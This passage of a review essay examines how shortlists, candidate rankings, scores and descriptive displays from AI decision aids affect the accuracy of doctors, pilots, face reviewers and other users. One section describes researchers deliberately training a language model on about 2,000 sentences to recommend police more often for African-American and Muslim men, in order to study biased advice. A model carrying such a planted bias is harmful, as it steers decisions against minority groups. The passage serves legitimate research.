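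High coverage makes leaving a poor bet. Let *C* be the coverage, *e* the share of bad lists that users leave for the right answer, and *w* the share of good lists on which the freedom to leave turns a right answer into a wrong one. An optional list is more accurate than a binding one only if

(1 − *C*) × *e* > *C* × *w*

At 90% coverage, *e* has to be more than nine times *w*. In the earlier example, users of an optional list with that coverage got 83 of 100 cases right. If a binding list had stopped them from rejecting the right answer on the list for a wrong one of their own in just three cases, they would have got 84 right.

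At 60% coverage, *e* needs to be only one and a half times *w*. The case for binding lists therefore depends on coverage staying high. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the lists start to omit the right diagnosis far more often, doctors will need a way to choose a diagnosis that is not listed.

Some of the advantage of binding lists also comes from cases where the user has no choice to make. When a binding list has only one label, the user must give it, so the classifier decides the case. This classifier was more accurate than the participants, so taking decisions away from them was likely to raise the score. The result could be different for a specialist who is more accurate than the software.

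### Finding the best length

The same experiment gives better evidence about list length than studies in which harder cases had longer lists, because it showed each photograph with lists of different lengths. Except on very easy photographs, people did better with shorter lists, as long as the list still included the right label.

A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to omit the right answer. The best compromise depends on the users, so a designer has to find it by testing. The 120 calibration pictures in this experiment allowed 120 possible settings, and trying each one on people would be slow.

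Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed this up by assuming that someone who picks the right label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses it would also have missed it on a longer list. One answer then shows what would have happened at many other settings. They test the middle setting, infer the outcome for at least half of the settings and repeat the process with the rest, so about seven answers can replace 120.

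The assumption can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done with a different list at the same moment. The researchers instead scrambled their data to violate the assumption for every picture. One version of the method still chose a setting whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best.

These results come from a single picture-sorting task that required no expertise. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez want to see similar experiments with doctors, but point out that even this one cost £7,150.

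### The wildfire game

A person making a series of decisions can sometimes repair an earlier mistake. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested binding lists on such a task, a computer game about fighting a forest fire, in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. The 1,600 participants each played ten games on a map of 100 squares. Every turn, the player put out one burning square, while the other fires could spread to the trees around them. The score was the number of squares still healthy when the last fire went out.

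An AI program trained on the game rated how useful it would be to put out each burning square. Players could click only on squares with ratings close to the highest, and the rest appeared faded. A single setting controlled how close the ratings had to be, so players could be limited to one square, allowed to choose any burning square, or given a range in between.

With the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The measure counts the squares that caught fire, so these players lost roughly 30% fewer squares than people without help.

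The AI alone was already far better than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from keeping people away from poor moves. The 2.31% gain over the AI suggests that people also added something by choosing among the good moves. The researchers picked the best of dozens of settings, which tends to overstate the gain, but a test on a narrow band of neighbouring settings also found a significant gain over the AI.

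No version of the game had optional lists, so the experiment cannot show that players needed to be restricted to the listed squares. Leaving out the best answer also matters less in the game than in diagnosis. If the list omits the best square, another may be nearly as good, and the player soon gets another turn. If a list of diagnoses omits sarcoidosis for a patient who has it, nothing else on the list is nearly as good.

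### People who would have been right alone

Requiring people to choose from a shortlist can raise average accuracy but still lead some people to a wrong answer when they would have been right without the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm.

Suppose a doctor would diagnose 76 of 100 patients correctly working alone and 85 with a binding list. The list omits the right diagnosis for eight patients, and the doctor alone would have been right about four of them. The list raises accuracy by nine percentage points, but it leaves those four patients worse off, so the rate of counterfactual harm is 4%.

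The assumption about shorter lists lets a designer measure this harm before any patient is exposed to the list. It holds that a doctor who can pick the right diagnosis from all the possible ones can also pick it from a shortlist that contains it. Harm then occurs only when the doctor is right alone and the list omits the answer, and the designer can count such cases from diagnoses that doctors made without any aid. Without the assumption, measuring the harm seems to require knowing what the same doctor would do both with the list and without it.

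The designer can also use the count to limit the harm. Take *n* past cases, choose a setting for the list, and let *k* be the number of cases in which the person was right but the list would have omitted the answer. The setting is acceptable if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 199 past cases and a limit of 1%, *k* can be at most 1. With fewer than 99 cases, no setting can pass the rule, even one that lists every option and so does no harm.

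Straitouri and colleagues applied this method to the noisy photographs with five classifiers. Every setting that removed any options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. This conflict between accuracy and safety appeared both in predictions of how people would use the lists and in the labels people actually chose from binding lists.

The method has gaps that would matter in a hospital. It counts all wrong answers as equally harmful, and a limit on average harm could still allow most of the harm to fall on one group of patients. If the designer replaces the assumption about shorter lists with a weaker one that experiments can test, the method gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

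People can reasonably disagree about how much this harm should count. Single-answer aids cause it too, and the AI's estimates probably overturned some of the 38 correct judgements that changed in the pathology experiment. A hospital that refused every aid that had ever led a doctor to abandon a correct judgement would have to refuse nearly all of them, including some that help many more patients than they harm. But a pathologist can ignore bad advice, whereas a doctor with a binding list may be sure that the patient has sarcoidosis and have no way to enter it. That gives doctors a stronger ground for complaint, and probably a good reason to reject the software.

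A hospital might keep much of the benefit by letting doctors choose an answer that is not on the list only after a second opinion. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

### Starting from the user's own list

Another way to protect right answers is to have the user go first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert list the plausible answers, and that an AI then remove unlikely ones and add ones that the expert overlooked. As in the shape-counting experiment, the designer sets separate limits on how often the AI drops a right answer and how often it fails to add one that the expert missed.

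Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists meeting both limits use two thresholds. For example, the AI might keep a doctor's diagnosis if it gives that diagnosis a probability of at least 3%, but add a new one only at 15% or more. In the hard scan described earlier, sarcoidosis just missed the list because the model gave it 14%. Under the two-threshold rule, it would stay on the list if the doctor had written it down.

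The designer sets the thresholds using past cases, calibrating separately on those where the expert's own list contained the right answer and those where it didn't. Noorani and colleagues tested this method on images, medical text and numerical estimates. With suitable limits, the combined lists contained the right answer more often than the expert's list or the AI's, or were shorter, or both. The tests measured the quality of the lists but not how well people would choose from them.

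Writing a list first also makes doctors think of possibilities before the software suggests any, which may be the main way it helps them catch missing answers. But doctors who know an AI will edit their lists may write them differently. Some might add every disease they can think of, and others might stop after one. Thresholds based on their old lists would then be wrong.

One version of the method deals with this by adjusting the thresholds as the true answers come in. Noorani and colleagues conclude that the designer cannot calibrate in advance when the person and the AI exchange several lists about the same case, because each list from the AI can change what the person proposes next.

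### Searching for a face

Face-recognition software produces shortlists that often lack the right answer. Police forces and passport offices use it to compare one photograph with a large database and retrieve the most similar faces, called candidates. A reviewer then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the photograph, but usually has no way of naming someone who is not on the list.

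The right person can be missing from the list because the database has no photograph of them or because the software ranked their photograph too low. Researchers measure the software's failures with the false negative identification rate. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* defines this as the share of searches for someone in the database in which that person's photograph falls outside the top ranks or scores below a similarity cut-off. The reviewer should answer "none of these" whether the software failed or the person was never in the database.

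In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people can tell whether a shortlist contains the right face, using Australian passport photographs. The software searched more than a million photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick the matching face or answer that there was no match.

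In the first experiment, 36 students had no time limit and got only 45.1% of the lists for adult applicants right. They did worse with adolescents (41.1%) and children (39.0%). The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff, with a limit of 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review applications | 24 | 48.1% |
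| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers averaged eight years of service, and such officers check about 60 candidate lists a day, but they were no more accurate than untrained people. Nor were longer-serving officers more accurate than newer ones. White and colleagues mention earlier research in which people improved at matching faces when they learned whether they had been right. Officers who review lists may seldom learn whether their decisions were correct.

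When no candidate matched, the examiners made about 25 percentage points fewer errors than the other groups. When one did match, they overlooked it as often as the other groups but picked a wrong face about 20 points less often. Their advantage was in recognising that two similar faces belonged to different people.

With only seven examiners, it is hard to tell whether training or talent explains the difference. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores on the same kind of test for seven super-recognizers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. They got 76% right, examiners 69% and students 46%. The gap between super-recognizers and examiners could easily be due to chance, but these scores suggest that an agency might gain as much from testing job applicants as from training staff.

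Real passport checks also differ from a test in which half of the lists contain a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. If officers picked a wrong face in half of the lists without a match, they would raise about 200 false alarms in 400 applications and catch at most one fraud. They presumably learn to reject most lists, which would reduce false alarms but could also make them miss the rare match.

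### Better searches, harder lists

Wrong candidates seem easier to reject when they come from a smaller database. In an older experiment, participants made about 30% errors when comparing a face with ten others that people had selected from a much smaller database, using photographs taken on the same day. Ageing explains part of the higher error rate with passport photographs, which were often taken many years apart. But it cannot explain the errors on lists without a match, where there was no older photograph of the person to recognise. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which could search a huge database for people who looked almost the same.

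*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* describes the same problem with fingerprints. A larger database is more likely to contain the true match, but it also contains closer look-alikes, which make the examiner's task harder. The same may be true of diagnoses. A doctor would be suspicious of a list with two absurd diseases, but good software removes the absurd ones and leaves three that all seem possible.

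Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested candidate lists of different lengths. With 100 faces, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers picked more wrong people, found fewer true matches, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists.

The timing of the answers suggests that the errors came from guessing. Correct answers tended to come quickly, and reviewers who had searched without success often went on to guess. When the list has no match, even a careful search will fail, and the reviewer should then reject the list. The guessing shows that many people find this hard. Showing more candidates reduces missing-answer errors, but it can also lead to more wrong picks when the answer is still missing.

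Layout matters too. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) copied the Italian police's system, which always returns 50 candidates. They had 180 people with no special training study a face for five seconds and then look for it among 50 candidates. Some saw the candidates in a grid, some four at a time, and others one at a time.

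When the face was missing from the candidates, people with the grid picked fewer wrong candidates. This is surprising because eyewitnesses usually make fewer false identifications when they see suspects one at a time. But unlike eyewitnesses at a police line-up, participants could bring back the original face and put it beside any candidate.

This side-by-side comparison is a direct measure of checking, but more of it was not associated with better decisions. People made fewer comparisons with the grid than with the other layouts. Among people who saw the grid, those who compared more often were more likely to pick a wrong face from a list that contained the right one. Comparing the faces probably did not cause these errors. People who were unsure may have compared more, much as reviewers in Heyer and colleagues' experiments took longer when they were about to guess.

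### How ranks and scores single out one candidate

Most search software puts the most similar candidate at the top, often with a score. A reviewer who sees "98" beside the first face may treat that face as the software's answer and discount the others. The list then works much like a single-answer aid. Rovira and colleagues found hints of this in a battle simulation.

The clearest evidence comes from fingerprint examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of real database searches before giving them to examiners. Placing a print at the top of the list made examiners spend more time on it and declare it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

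Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar study with faces. They showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. They randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, then chose one or rejected all three.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong identifications |
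|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

People rated a face as more similar when it had a higher score, but they did not choose it more often. The candidate with a score of 98 was always listed first, but even the high score and top rank together had no visible effect on which face people chose. Stewart and Kukucka treat the result as evidence of automation bias, which is fair for the ratings but not for the identifications. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because only 110 people picked a face and each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points.

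A more serious problem is that, when shown three unremarkable candidates, 74% of participants picked an innocent man, regardless of his score.

Background information did affect the choice in a second task. One candidate supposedly had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the military. The man with the convictions received 51.2% of the wrong identifications, about twice as many as either of the others. But the candidates were all White in the score task and all Black in the background task. Most participants were White, and people often find it harder to compare faces of another race, so the results don't prove that background information has more influence than a score.

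### What a label changes

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied single pairs of faces rather than lists, but their results help explain how a rank or score might influence people's judgements. Volunteers judged whether 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

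When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly accepted them as the same person 25% of the time with a "same" label, 17% with a "different" label and 19% with no label. When the faces belonged to the same person, volunteers recognised the match 72% of the time with a "same" label and 66% with a "different" label. It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted humans.

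Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what the labels changed. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell two kinds of case apart, from the threshold, which is how much evidence they require before they say yes. An earlier team had suspected that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should reduce sensitivity. Sensitivity was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different" and 1.24 with "same", differences small enough to be due to chance. The threshold clearly moved, and people required less similarity to judge that two faces matched when the label was "same".

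Lowering the threshold is sensible if the software is usually right, but it is dangerous when the list contains no match, because one candidate is still ranked first. If ranks affect reviewers as these labels do, the reviewer will require the least evidence for the innocent person who looks most like the one being sought.

Poor images may make this worse. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that reviewers relied more on the software's decision when masks hid part of the face. They also became less accurate but stayed just as confident, apparently unaware of how much the software was influencing them. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether they based their judgment on the face or on the software's label.

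### Shuffled lists and planted faces

An agency can hide the scores and shuffle the candidates so that none of them stands out. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe a fingerprint service that is considering this and call for more research on how it would affect examiners' work. Examiners there already finish analysing the print from the crime scene before they see any candidates. This stops them from working backwards from a candidate's clear print and finding details in a smudged crime-scene print that may not be there.

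Stewart and Kukucka also suggest a compromise in which the reviewer records a decision, then sees the scores and may change the decision. The record would show how much the scores had influenced the reviewer.

Hiding the order makes searches longer when the software is good. If the match is usually at the top, a reviewer with a ranked list of 50 finds it at once. With a shuffled list, the reviewer has to look through about 25 faces on average to reach it, and reviewers seem to start guessing during long searches. Shuffling probably suits a list of five or ten better than a list of 50.

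Shuffling also doesn't reveal that the right person is missing. In a well-run eyewitness line-up, most of the faces belong to people known to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has made a known mistake. In a database search, every candidate is a possible suspect, so a wrong pick looks just like a right one. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had died before it. If half the faces on a list were planted this way and looked as similar to the searched face as the others, about half of all random guesses would land on a planted face and be recognized as mistakes.

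White and colleagues suggest planting known matches and innocent faces in the lists that officers review at work. The matches would show how often officers reject a list that contains the right person, and the innocent faces would show how often they choose someone when they should reject the list.

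## Aids that describe a case and recommend nothing

A descriptive aid gives no shortlist, so it can't steer users away from the right answer by leaving it off. If a patient has sarcoidosis, a doctor who reads that a shadow in the lung has grown still has to think of that disease, but the aid doesn't suggest that the diagnosis is one of three others.

Comparing a descriptive aid with a single-answer aid can also show how much of a recommendation's influence comes from telling people what to do. The comparison works only if the two aids give the same information, and few experiments have met that condition.

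### Status and command displays

The best-known comparison is the icing experiment that Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that reported where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The location matters because a stall caused by ice on the tailplane requires roughly the opposite recovery from one caused by ice on the wing.

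Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially when the display gave commands. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are preferable unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Crocoll and Coury had similarly found in 1990 that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status reports in a simulated air-defence task where people identified aircraft.

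The wrong status reports still did harm. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tailplane and knows the procedure for that has little left to decide. The status display leaves one more step at which the pilot might notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as reported, and that step may be the only difference between the two displays. With nine pilots in each group, the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain.

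### One warning in two wordings

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) came much closer to changing only the wording. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

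One group of participants worked without AI. The others saw a language model's output in one of two wordings. The prescriptive version recommended an action, such as calling for police help. The descriptive version only flagged a risk of violence, and showed no flag where the prescriptive version would have recommended medical help. For each wording, some participants had an unbiased model and others had one that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to produce that bias.

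The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no effect. If people would call the police for 40% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 means they would call them for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation. Bold figures are statistically significant.

| | No AI | Advice, unbiased | Advice, biased | Flag, unbiased | Flag, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians** (number) | 102 | 87 | 90 | 80 | 79 |
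| African-American man | 0.84 | 0.72 | **1.54** | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Muslim man | 0.85 | 0.98 | **1.49** | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Model suggested police | – | **2.74** | **2.82** | **1.57** | 0.87 |
| **Non-experts** (number) | 108 | 114 | 103 | 94 | 97 |
| African-American man | 1.10 | 0.89 | **1.55** | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.07 | **1.72** | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Model suggested police | – | **2.87** | **3.82** | 1.18 | 0.99 |

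Without AI, neither group treated the men differently by race or religion. Biased advice made both groups call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and clinical experience did not clearly reduce this effect. Biased flags had no detectable effect of this kind.

Under the instructions, a flag for violence implied calling the police almost as directly as the advice did. People followed the advice but mostly disregarded the flag, which is good evidence that telling people what to do influences them beyond the information it conveys. However, wording was not the only difference, since people given advice saw a message on every call, while people given flags saw nothing when the model judged a call safe.

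Among clinicians, the difference between following biased advice (2.82) and biased flags (0.87) is far too large to be due to chance, according to a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, but the difference in the effect of race (1.54 against 1.12) could easily be. Adam and colleagues also can't rule out that participants had biases of their own, because stating a man's race or religion outright may not trigger the prejudice that a name, a voice or a photograph would.

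### Why clinicians followed the unbiased flags

Clinicians called the police more often when the unbiased model raised a flag, but not when the biased model did. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians took some notice of flags because they were used to decision-support tools. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues tentatively propose that clinicians may have found so many alarms unreasonable and begun to discount them.

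Another possible explanation is that clinicians compared each flag with the call summary. A flag prompted by a man's religion would often have had nothing in his behaviour to support it. But the two odds ratios, 1.57 and 0.87, come from about 80 clinicians each. By the same rough calculation, the difference between them is of borderline statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

The non-experts' responses are a reason not to read too much into the result. They showed no clear sign of following flags from either model, which protected them from the biased one but also meant they gained nothing from the other. The experiment measured how far people followed the model and whether they treated groups of men differently, so an aid that people ignored would look safe on both measures. It did not measure how often people sent the right kind of help.

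### Risk scores

In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 British family doctors read descriptions of 20 patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer the patient to a specialist. They then saw an algorithm's risk score, with no recommendation, and could change their answers. They changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

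A 3% rate of switching isn't necessarily too low. If most of the first decisions were sound, few needed to change, and doctors had no reason to switch when the score confirmed their decision. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the score, which tends to make people less willing to accept advice.

Some clinicians like to compare a score with their own assessment. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team had struggled to explain satisfactorily how the model worked, but clinicians came to trust its predictions once a simple graph let them compare its output with their own assessment. The trial involved only nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had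 decided on treatment, so the study shows what made the software acceptable to them but not whether it improved their decisions.

Comparing their own judgment with an aid's information can also reassure people. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians planned treatment with several kinds of AI information, including risk predictions, what other clinicians had done, and recommended plans. When clinicians agreed with the AI, most often its information matched an assessment or plan they already had, which could make them more confident. Less often, they had no plan of their own and adopted one from the AI. A risk score that matches a doctor's mistaken assessment may therefore make the mistake harder to correct, even though the score recommends nothing.

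### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a more ambitious descriptive aid and illustrates it with two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, and will do the same for any alternative you mention. Most decision aids work like Bluster, but only three of more than 100 people preferred him when Miller described the two friends at a talk.

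Miller bases his argument on how people reach a diagnosis. A doctor notices symptoms, thinks of diseases that could explain them, and looks for evidence that separates those diseases. When software recommends a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why it did so. Explanations help with that but do little to help the doctor identify the disease. Miller wants software to supply the evidence that bears on each disease the doctor is considering, without recommending one. He calls this evaluative AI.

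Miller intends this approach only for decisions with medium or high stakes that don't come up often, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It may also take more effort than people like to give. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance. The show of hands at his talk is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose at work.

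Miller also allows the software to narrow the options to a manageable set before it presents the evidence. Such an aid still produces a shortlist, which can omit a diagnosis such as sarcoidosis.

### Putting a number on evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an aid of this kind for estimating whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a possible answer *h* and a fact *x* about the house,

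weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) / P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

A positive weight supports the answer, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means that the fact is irrelevant.

In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of other houses have an excellent kitchen. An excellent kitchen therefore triples the odds that a house is high-priced, which gives it a weight of log 3, or about +1.1. If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others lack a fireplace, the lack of one has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.4. If the two facts are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. When one house in three is high-priced, this lowers the probability from 33% to 27%.

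The user sees a bar for each fact under each price. When all the prices are equally common at the start, the model can predict the price with the largest total, so a user can usually work out the unstated recommendation by adding up the bars.

### A test that favoured the evidence display

Le and colleagues had 302 people judge 12 houses with one of three displays. The first gave the model's predicted price and the evidence for it. The second gave the same evidence but hid the price it referred to. The third gave the evidence for and against each of the three possible prices, with no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

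The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's prediction, whether or not they could see it.

| Display | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 |
| Evidence with the prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 |

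When people saw evidence on all three prices, over-reliance was about 21 percentage points lower than when they saw a prediction, and under-reliance was about 7 points higher. They agreed with the model less often, but were better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones, as the last column shows. They also did better on a score that penalises confident mistakes, and took no longer.

The experiment had no group without an aid, so it is hard to say what the 53.3% means. A house that misleads the model may mislead people too, and some of them would have made the same mistake alone. The rate was almost identical with the second display, which people found hard to interpret, so much of the remaining "over-reliance" probably had little to do with the aid.

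How useful the trade is depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, and everyone who departed from a wrong prediction found the right price. The second assumption is the one most favorable to the evidence display. The evidence display would then produce more right answers only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. If half of those people found the right price, the threshold would be about 61%. In the experiment, the model was right 50% of the time.

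The display also did not protect people from misleading evidence. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured "medium" and counted against the correct answer, "high". Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose "medium".

### A test that found no gain

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants had 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and health. The table gives the average Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

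| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group was meant to represent Miller's proposal. It had the worst average Brier score, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Of its 91 people, 57 opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6. The evidence seems to have replaced some of their own thinking about the case, which Miller hoped to avoid.

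Several differences might explain why the two experiments had different results. Kornowicz made participants click to see the evidence, which Le and colleagues displayed on the screen, and gave them 20 facts to weigh instead of six. He also used fewer cases and paid more for each, to imitate a higher-stakes decision, but he concedes that the bonuses may still have been too small to make people study the evidence closely.

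The number of possible answers may matter more than any of these. When the only answers are high and low income, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and there is no set of rival hypotheses to explore. With three house prices, people could see that "low" and "medium" were close and "high" was far behind.

The income model was also more accurate on the test cases. It was right for 15 of the 20 people in the pool, while the housing model was right for half of the houses. A design that helps people resist bad predictions is less useful when fewer predictions are bad. Kornowicz adds that his model wasn't much better than the participants, which limited how much any display of its predictions could help them.

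### Same accuracy, different errors

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether a recommendation might change what errors people make without changing how many. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone, one explored evidence without a recommendation, and three received the AI's recommendation, by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The AI was right 70% of the time.

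Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold for saying yes did, as with the labels on pairs of faces. All three groups with recommendations required less evidence to say yes than people without AI. Tools for exploring alternatives did not prevent this when a recommendation was also on the screen. People who had only the evidence had roughly the same threshold as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people with a plain recommendation.

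Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and in a criminal investigation a lower threshold would mean more false accusations. But people working alone were very cautious in this task, with a threshold of about 1.16 on a scale where 0 is neutral. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, so people still leaned towards saying no. Whether the shift is a bias or a correction depends on which error is worse. Evidence without a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.09. The difference between the two designs is too small for the experiment to firmly establish that their effects differ.

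Researchers are still working out what counts as good evidence in evaluative AI. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose building evaluative AI on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing claims and the reasons that support or attack them. Several models could then contribute arguments about the same hypothesis. This might expose misleading evidence like the evidence that misled everyone about the house, if the models don't all make the same mistake.

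### Explanations with and without an answer

A simpler way to withhold a recommendation is to show the AI's explanation without its answer. This worked badly in the house-price task. When people saw the evidence but not the price it supported, their answers differed from the model's correct predictions 41% of the time, and many ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell what it supported.

Gajos and Mamykina had better results in an experiment on nutrition. People who saw only the AI's explanation learned more about nutrition than people without AI, but those who received a recommendation after making their own choice did not. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in that task made the answer more obvious. The AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone reasons from a wrong explanation.

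In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what an explanation adds once the answer is visible. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's verdict alone, and with the verdict plus written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The AI was right 80% of the time.

Written reasons made people follow the verdict more, whether it was right or wrong. Among the tutors, over-reliance rose from 66% with the verdict alone to 75% with written reasons, and under-reliance fell from 21% to 16%. Highlighting had no significant effect on either measure. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, although both made people slower. The written reasons seem to have persuaded people to accept the verdict more than they helped them check it.

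Without AI, people were wrong on about half of the items the AI got wrong. The AI's verdict therefore caused only part of the error that Chen and colleagues count as over-reliance. This supports the suspicion that the same is true of the houses.

### When a summary alone was not enough

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker support for description. In the study, 35 clinicians worked on 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with a display that summarised the patient's information as it came in, or with the same display plus a risk score and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

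With the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), not a significant improvement. The difference between the two displays was not significant either. The experiment shows that the full display helped, but leaves open whether the summary alone helps and whether the recommendation caused the improvement.

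The timing is a further reason for doubt. In about a third of the decisions with the full display, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Among final answers given while the case was still unfolding, 64% were right with the full display and 55% with the summary alone, although the two displays looked the same at that stage. The recommendation can't have improved an answer that a clinician gave before seeing it. Some clinicians later corrected a wrong early answer, which removed it from this comparison and raised the full-display figure, but there were probably too few of them to explain most of the gap.

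The recommendation did little visible harm. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and changed a right answer to a wrong one twice after seeing an incorrect recommendation. They had usually formed a view by the time it appeared, and several said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think. A recommendation shown after clinicians have formed a view may challenge that view, which a summary of the facts does not do.

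### Lists of diagnoses before the search begins

Doctors tend to think of a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those first ideas guide what they ask. An aid can give the doctor a list of possible diagnoses at that point without recommending any of them. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested such a list on 297 British family doctors, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness.

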